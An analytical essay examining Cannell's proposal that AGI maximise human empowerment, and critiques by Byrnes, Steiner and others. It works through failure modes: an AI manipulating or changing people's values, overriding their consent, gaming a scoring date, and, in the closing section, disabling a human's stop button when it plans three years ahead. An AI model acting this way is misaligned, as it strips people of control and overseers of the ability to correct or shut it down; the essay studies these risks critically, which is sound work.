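The assistants in the last section did small jobs, such as opening doors or steadying a spacecraft. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, a 2022 forum post, Cannell proposes the same objective for AI that surpasses people at nearly everything. He thought of it independently and only later found that Franzmeyer and colleagues had already tested a version. In the comments, several readers argued that such an AI could give people a great deal of power and still keep them from getting what they want.

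### Four propositions

Cannell's argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities about as broad as a person's. He claims that at least one of these propositions must be true:

1. In realistic environments, agents with different goals don't converge on seeking empowerment.
2. A drive for approximate empowerment isn't useful for AGI.
3. AGI will not learn models of itself and others.
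4. The difference between an altruistic and a selfish AGI comes down to whose empowerment its utility function contains.

He finds the first three propositions hard to believe, which leaves the fourth. Instrumental convergence seems obvious to him, and if it holds, some approximation of empowerment should be useful. An AI that predicts the world well must also have a model of itself and of the people in it.

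In Cannell's design, the altruistic agent differs only slightly from the selfish one. It chooses its plans in the same four steps, but looks for other people in the predicted futures instead of itself. Suppose one plan would give the AI 6 bits of empowerment and Ada 2, and another would give the AI 3 and Ada 5. The selfish agent chooses the first plan and the altruistic agent the second. Cannell compares this to the golden rule. The AI treats Ada as it would want an AI to treat it if it were in her place and cared mostly about the long term.

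The main attraction is that the AI doesn't need a detailed model of human values. An AI's plan for Ada's next thousand years based on her love of sailing would fail if she lost interest or if the AI had misread her, but the means to do whatever she turns out to want would still be useful. A comment on *Questions about Value Lock-in, Paternalism, and Empowerment*, another forum post from 2022, makes the same case by treating empowerment as a simple bound on the long-term part of humanity's utility function, so that designers don't have to model that part precisely enough to prevent drift.

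### A case the list leaves out

One commenter objected that all four propositions could be false, and that Cannell gave no compelling argument to the contrary. The discussion contains no reply from him. The objection is correct. Even if agents do converge on seeking empowerment as a means, a drive for it helps AGI learn, and AGI models itself and others, one such AGI could have the final goal of curing diseases and another that of enriching itself. The first is more altruistic, but the two differ in what they would use their power for, not in whose empowerment they maximise.

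A weaker claim still holds, which is that anyone who can build a selfish AGI that maximises its own empowerment could try to build an altruistic one by changing whose empowerment it maximises. Cannell concludes that nearly every technical objection to the altruistic version also applies to the selfish one. He acknowledges that this doesn't make alignment automatic, though it may make it easier than many people expected.

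But the two versions don't get the same feedback. A selfish agent that overestimates its own options will find out when it tries to use them. If an altruistic agent overestimates Ada's options, Ada fails when she tries to use them, and the agent may remain as capable as before.

Steven Byrnes, who studies AI safety and the brain, doubted that an AI would acquire a robust concept of empowerment just by learning about the world. His reason was that he had no idea how someone should spend a trillion dollars to empower a pet turtle as much as possible. Cannell replied that he would build the measure into the AI as its core utility, so the AI wouldn't have to learn the concept. This answers where the concept comes from, but someone would still have to decide what counts as an action or an outcome for a turtle.

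Byrnes also asked how training would make an AI care about others. A person who feels bad about someone else's helplessness can help them, but can also avoid thinking about them or stop regarding them as someone who matters. Cannell answered that his post doesn't propose a training method, and that a selfish AI's utility function also has to refer to the right part of its world model. But an AI that lost track of itself would soon get into trouble, whereas one that lost track of inconvenient people might not.

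It would also be hard to check which version one had built. According to Cannell's post, an altruistic AGI would at first seek power for itself, like a selfish one, so people couldn't tell the two apart by their words or actions. He suggests testing AIs in isolated simulated worlds, where the difference might show earlier, and examining their internal workings. These checks matter more if he is right that the two designs are so similar, because a small mistake could turn one into the other.

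### Saving for someone who wants to spend

Charlie Steiner, another commenter, objected that an AI that only wants him to be powerful doesn't care what he might use the power for. It would even oppose his using it, because he would then have less. He argued that under such an AI, a human, a sadist and a machine that wants only paperclips would all end up wanting nothing but power. He compared changing values to water running downhill, which sometimes stops in a nearby pond but too often reaches the ocean, where it loses all trace of where it started.

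Cannell replied that maximising empowerment conflicts with a person's values only when the person is impatient. But the agent described two sections ago, which wanted one of eight outcomes, had to give up the other seven however patient it was. For conflicts caused by impatience, Cannell again relied on learned human values to cover the short term. He also suggested giving the AI the same discount rate as people, but warned that taking this too far would make empowerment a worse guide to their values.

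Cannell also argued from uncertainty. Any error in a model of human values grows over time, so an AI planning for the distant future should consider a very wide range of possible utility functions. He thinks maximising empowerment is equivalent to this for many kinds of values. However, averaging over random goals gives the POWER measure of Turner and colleagues, which can rank risky plans differently from empowerment. The uncertainty also ends when Ada makes up her mind. An AI that had kept her options open for her sake should then help her use them, but one that maximises her empowerment has no reason to.

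In a later exchange, Byrnes and Cannell discussed a future in which an AI first accumulates power for people, who then spend it on what they value. Byrnes liked this outcome but doubted that the AI would allow it, because it would foresee the spending and prevent it while it still could. Cannell suggested having the AI maximise people's empowerment at a set date, such as 2048, so that it would have no reason to interfere with how they used it in 2049. Byrnes agreed that this would solve the particular problem he had raised.

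A date creates new problems, though. Until 2048, the AI would still oppose any spending that left Ada with fewer options in that year. It could also take out loans in her name that fall due in 2049, since only her options in 2048 affect its score. Cannell would replace the single date with a schedule that counts empowerment at many times, and add a learned discount rate and learned short-term values. The schedule gives the AI a reason to protect Ada's options in 2049, but also a reason to oppose her spending before then. How much it lets her spend depends on the learned values, so the design still needs a good model of what she values.

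One commenter drew a similar lesson from the copilot that kept a lunar lander hovering. The commenter argued that an AI with too short a horizon is short-sighted, while one with too long a horizon never lets people spend their money, so human empowerment isn't safe to maximise. Cannell replied that the game was too short to test his own claim. He said a pilot with limited fuel, and years of life ahead after a safe landing, would have more options by landing. He is right about this pilot, but only because landing leads to new options, and a longer horizon doesn't help someone whose goal leads to no new options.

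### Making a person want power

Byrnes asked how the empowerment formula would distinguish between two cases. In the first, an AI spends Monday gathering resources and gives them to a person on Tuesday. In the second, it spends Monday brainwashing the person into wanting more power, so that from Tuesday on they gather more resources themselves. The first is good and the second is bad, but both can leave the person with more options.

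Empowerment is defined as a maximum over action probabilities, so it doesn't depend on what the person wants. Brainwashing Ada therefore doesn't change her empowerment in her present state, but it does change which states she will be in later. Suppose she has eight options this year and a 50 per cent chance of using them all up on one thing, which would leave her no choice next year. Her expected empowerment next year is then 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 bits. If the AI persuades her never to use them up, it is 3 bits.

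Cannell's first answer was that an AI more capable than people would do better to produce wealth for Ada directly than to turn her into someone who produces it. But the AI would still have an incentive to change her. If it doubles her options to 16 and leaves her wishes alone, her expected empowerment next year is 0.5 × 4 = 2 bits. Persuading her not to spend would raise it to 4 bits. The gain from changing her mind is therefore 2 bits, up from 1.5 before the AI made her richer.

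His other answer was that the AI must preserve Ada's identity. To calculate her future empowerment, the AI has to find her in that future, so it can't simply replace her with someone else. Steiner agreed that this requirement was reasonable but pointed out that the AI would treat it only as a constraint. It would look for the being with the most control that still passed its test for being Ada. For example, if the test allowed one trait in ten to change, the AI would change that many, probably starting with the traits that make people spend.

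*Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* concedes part of this. Cannell expects the AI to use clever words to steer people towards greater empowerment, and eventually to change some aspects of their minds, but he thinks instrumental convergence makes such changes likely to be in people's long-term interest. He also accepts that maximising empowerment alone could strip away some human values, though not most of them. He thinks the values that conflict most with empowerment are also the most likely to change as humanity develops, so locking them into an AI could be disastrous.

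Byrnes replied that these are the values that determine what the future contains. He accepted that they might change, but he cared a great deal about how. Cannell expected competition to favour empowerment among future people anyway, and thought that a varied, cosmopolitan society would result. But a prediction about which values will survive is not a reason to want an AI that speeds up the process.

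In their later exchange, Byrnes gave a more specific example. Suppose a system of automatically enforced contracts let people cooperate better than trust and friendship do. An AI could introduce it and remove people's capacity for friendship, which might leave them with more power. Byrnes would still consider this a terrible loss. Cannell thought three things would prevent it: the learned short-term values, a cautious definition of the humanity to be empowered, and control over the discount schedule. None of them follows from the goal of empowering people, so the designers would have to get each one right separately.

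### Are status and fun ends in themselves?

Whether losing friendship or fun would matter depends on why people want them. Byrnes saw two ways to read Cannell's claim that the desires for status and fun come from empowerment. Our genes might make us want empowerment, and we might then learn that status is a way to get it. Or they might make us want status directly, because status gave our ancestors more options and hence more descendants. On the first reading, an AI could replace status with a more effective means to empowerment, but on the second, people want status for its own sake.

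Byrnes rejected the first reading, because people and animals act out of curiosity or for fun long before they could know that this increases their empowerment. Cannell mostly agreed with the second, and described a hierarchy in which reproductive fitness leads to empowerment, and empowerment to curiosity and fun. He added that people learn the usefulness of some things, such as money, so quickly that they may also have more direct ways of estimating empowerment.

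Cannell later moved closer to the first reading. He argued that the desire for status isn't innate but develops very early, through the same mechanism by which infants learn to control their limbs. A child soon discovers that its parents' beliefs and feelings greatly affect what happens to it, so it tries to influence those beliefs and feelings too. Byrnes still considered the desire for status innate. Cannell didn't think heritability would settle the matter, because genes could affect status-seeking indirectly, for example by making some children more curious and others more interested in keeping their options open.

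Byrnes also questioned whether empowerment explains anything here. Fear of heights protects a person's options, but it protects their reproductive fitness just as well, and it is simpler to say that it stops people from falling off cliffs. Similarly, a quick temper can increase someone's influence by discouraging others from provoking them, but the person may simply be irritable and never have thought of this.

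The infants smiled when their kicks moved a mobile, which supports Cannell's view that some liking for control appears very early. This doesn't show that a liking for status or friendship develops out of it. Better evidence would come from children who gain status without gaining influence. If they enjoy the status from the start, and keep enjoying it as they learn that it brings them no influence, it is hard to argue that they learned to like status because it leads to control.

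Even if Cannell is right about the origin of these desires, it doesn't follow that an AI may replace what people desire. Someone may take up the piano to impress others and end up loving music. They would then object to an AI that took away the piano and gave them a better way to impress people. An altruistic AI has to care about what people want now, which can't be determined from a theory of how they came to want it.

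### People who want fewer options

A user called JenniferRM asked Cannell about a harder case, in which someone spends 500 years climbing mountains, proving theorems and skiing on the moons of Saturn, then decides that they no longer want to live. Cannell answered that an AI maximising this person's empowerment would never want them to give up, but that if it had already made them very powerful, its wishes might no longer matter. An AI that empowered humanity as a whole might accept some such deaths, because they would hardly reduce humanity's total empowerment.

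JenniferRM replied that the design would have failed if people had to overpower or negotiate with the AI to get something they might validly want. The problem wouldn't be limited to decisions about death, since the AI would object to anything less than maximum empowerment. Another commenter mentioned tourists who take a submarine deep into the ocean and protesters who have themselves tied to a tree. People sometimes want to commit to a decision and accept that it limits them.

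Suppose Ada has four ways to spend the next few years. The AI could also arrange a place for her at a remote research station that she couldn't leave during that time. The offer raises her empowerment from 2 bits to log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits, but if she accepts it, her empowerment is 0 bits until she returns. An AI that adds up her empowerment over the years scores highest if the offer stays open and she never accepts it. It therefore scores higher by talking her out of going than by forbidding her to go.

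Cannell counts suicide as a point in favour of empowerment. He argues that an AI guided by people's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what they would want if they knew more and had thought longer, would prevent suicide too. His example is Bob, a happy man who becomes suicidal after a cosmic ray hits his brain and causes a tumour. Bob would have wanted someone to prevent this, and even afterwards he would probably accept a cure. Cannell thinks nearly all suicidal people would choose to end their suffering without dying if they could.

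This is a strong argument for treating Bob. It doesn't cover the protesters or the person in JenniferRM's example, who isn't described as ill or suffering. One commenter pointed out that euthanasia is legal in several countries, and considered it the moral choice in some situations. The argument also relies on what Bob would want with a healthy brain, so the AI needs a model of his values to know that overriding him is right. An empowerment objective would rule out his death either way, even if he had no illness to cure.

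Cannell gave consent even less weight in his other arguments. He argued that as people gain foresight, they will care more about the distant future and hence about empowerment. He also argued that most people don't want others to kill themselves, and that even weak preferences of this kind would eventually prevail once everyone's wishes are combined. By that reasoning, a large enough majority with a mild preference could decide whether someone else may die. He conceded that individual empowerment is an incomplete goal, but maintained that some broader form of it would be safe.

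JenniferRM proposed a separate rule that an AI never act on a person without their consent. The AI would notice when someone was trying to increase their options, offer a way to do it, and accept a refusal. The empowerment objective doesn't require consent. If moving Ada to another city would raise her empowerment from 2 to 4 bits, her refusal matters only if overriding it would reduce her empowerment by more than the 2 bits gained.

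### Control without understanding

In everyday speech, an empowered person can get what they want. One commenter described an extreme case in which a person has a great deal of empowerment but no ability to get what they want. An AI places the person in front of a box that encrypts everything they do and uses the result to determine the fate of the universe. Each action leads to a different universe, so the capacity is enormous, but the person has no idea which action leads to which universe.

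A lift with four buttons illustrates the problem. The buttons take Ada to her home, her office, the station and the hospital. Each button always takes her to its own destination, so her empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

Now suppose the AI removes the labels and rewires the buttons in an order she doesn't know. Each button still leads to exactly one place, and no two lead to the same one, so her empowerment is still 2 bits. But if she wants to go home, she has only one chance in four of pressing the right button. Heitzig and Potham's measure of individual power, with an exponent of 2, falls from log₂ 4 = 2 bits to log₂ (4 × 0.25²) = −2 bits.

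The change doesn't affect channel capacity, which depends only on the probability of each outcome after each action. Renaming all the buttons would leave it the same, and the formula doesn't include Ada's beliefs about them.

One remedy is to calculate the probabilities from what Ada knows. To her, every button is equally likely to lead to each of the four places, so her context-free empowerment is zero. She could learn the new order from three different trips, but with good encryption and a vast number of actions, she would never learn enough. Cannell argues that an AI's own empowerment should count only what it could realistically work out how to do. Applying the same rule to people would exclude the box. The AI would then need a model of what each person understands, which requires much more than replacing its own empowerment with theirs.

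The commenter's other criticism, that people often prefer to limit their own power, would apply even if Ada understood the box perfectly. They may want others to have some power, fear that it would corrupt them, or not want to be able to destroy the sun with a typo. Adding a fifth button to the lift, one that destroyed the sun, would raise Ada's empowerment to 2.32 bits. Cannell does not reply to either criticism in the discussion.

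### Whom to empower, and how to add people up

Cannell leaves open whose empowerment should count. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* considers all of humanity, animals, aliens, the dead, fictional beings and the Earth, and answers "maybe yes", depending on how broadly the AI recognises agents. He thinks agency exists at different levels, since the two halves of a brain can act as separate agents and a company can act as a single agent. Another forum user pointed out that an AI might see people as collections of atoms, or might count their clothes and phones as part of them. Each view would give it a different idea of what people can do.

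Cannell expects that an AI serving a fixed list of people might try to end reproduction, since children take up resources. A broader definition of whom to empower would weaken this tendency. He also finds it plausible that the AI would want people to move their minds onto computers and reduce the biological population. He compares this to the falling birth rates of rich countries, but people there choose to have fewer children.

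When people want different things, the AI also has to combine their empowerment. Cannell acknowledges that this may require a theory of collective decisions, but suggests that treating humanity as a single coordinated agent might be enough. Suppose Ada and Ben share a room with four temperature settings. Ada could always decide, or they could each choose a setting and then toss a coin to determine whose choice counts. Each regards the other's choice as random.

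| Who decides | Ada | Ben | Sum | Treated as one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Coin toss | 0.45 bits | 0.45 bits | 0.90 bits | 2 bits |

With the coin toss, the room ends up at Ada's chosen setting five times in eight, because Ben sometimes chooses the same one. The uncertainty reduces her empowerment to 0.45 bits. An AI that maximises the sum would therefore let one person decide the setting. Treating Ada and Ben as one agent gives 2 bits in both cases, since they could get any setting by choosing the same one. This measure doesn't reflect the conflict between them, and it would be just as high if Ben had no say.

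Heitzig and Potham's combined measure does rate the coin toss higher, at −0.36 bits against −2.09 with ξ = 1, because it gives extra weight to the person with less power.

A plain sum also depends on how many people there are. A thousand people with 1 bit each have a total of 1,000 bits, while a hundred people with 9 bits each have only 900. If minds ran on computers and were easy to copy, an AI could raise the total by creating huge numbers of people with very few options. An average would avoid this, but the AI could then raise its score by preventing the birth of anyone likely to have fewer options than average.

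### Paternalism and the power to say stop

An AI that tries to empower Ada can still be paternalistic, overriding her for her own good. Although it doesn't seem to need a view about how she should live, it assumes that she should keep her options, and it would act on that assumption even when she disagrees. This can be as intrusive as acting on any other opinion about her good.

Protecting people from their own mistakes is another difficulty. Cannell agreed in another discussion that a perfectly empowering AI could still lead to a worse future than one that fully shared human values, because people might use their power badly. Another participant asked how one would tell an AI to empower people as they are and not as ideal reasoners. An AI that assumed Ada never made mistakes would give her the button that destroys the sun. An AI that took her mistakes into account could remove the button,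 but to distinguish her mistakes from choices that only looked odd, it would need a model of what she wants.

People could protect themselves against such errors by keeping the ability to correct the AI or switch it off. Researchers call an AI "corrigible" if it accepts this. In his post, Cannell argues that corrigibility is useful only if the AI doesn't start with the right utility function, and he is unsure whether it would help in designs that combine empowerment with learned values. By his own test it should help, because empowerment, as he has since conceded, covers only the long-term part of what people want, and learned values can be wrong.

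He also told JenniferRM that no one would need to negotiate with an AI that seeks a person's empowerment, because it wants to give them power, including power over itself. Whether it gives them power over itself can depend on how far ahead it looks. Suppose Ada can bring about eight outcomes each year with the AI's help, which is 3 bits. A button that permanently stops the AI gives her a ninth, for log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits, but after she presses it she can bring about only four outcomes a year by herself, which is 2 bits. If she has a one in four chance of pressing it each year, her expected total over two years is 6.05 bits with the button and 6 bits without it, so an AI that looks two years ahead would leave the button alone. Over three years, the totals are 8.71 bits with the button and 9 bits without it, so an AI that looks three years ahead would disable it.
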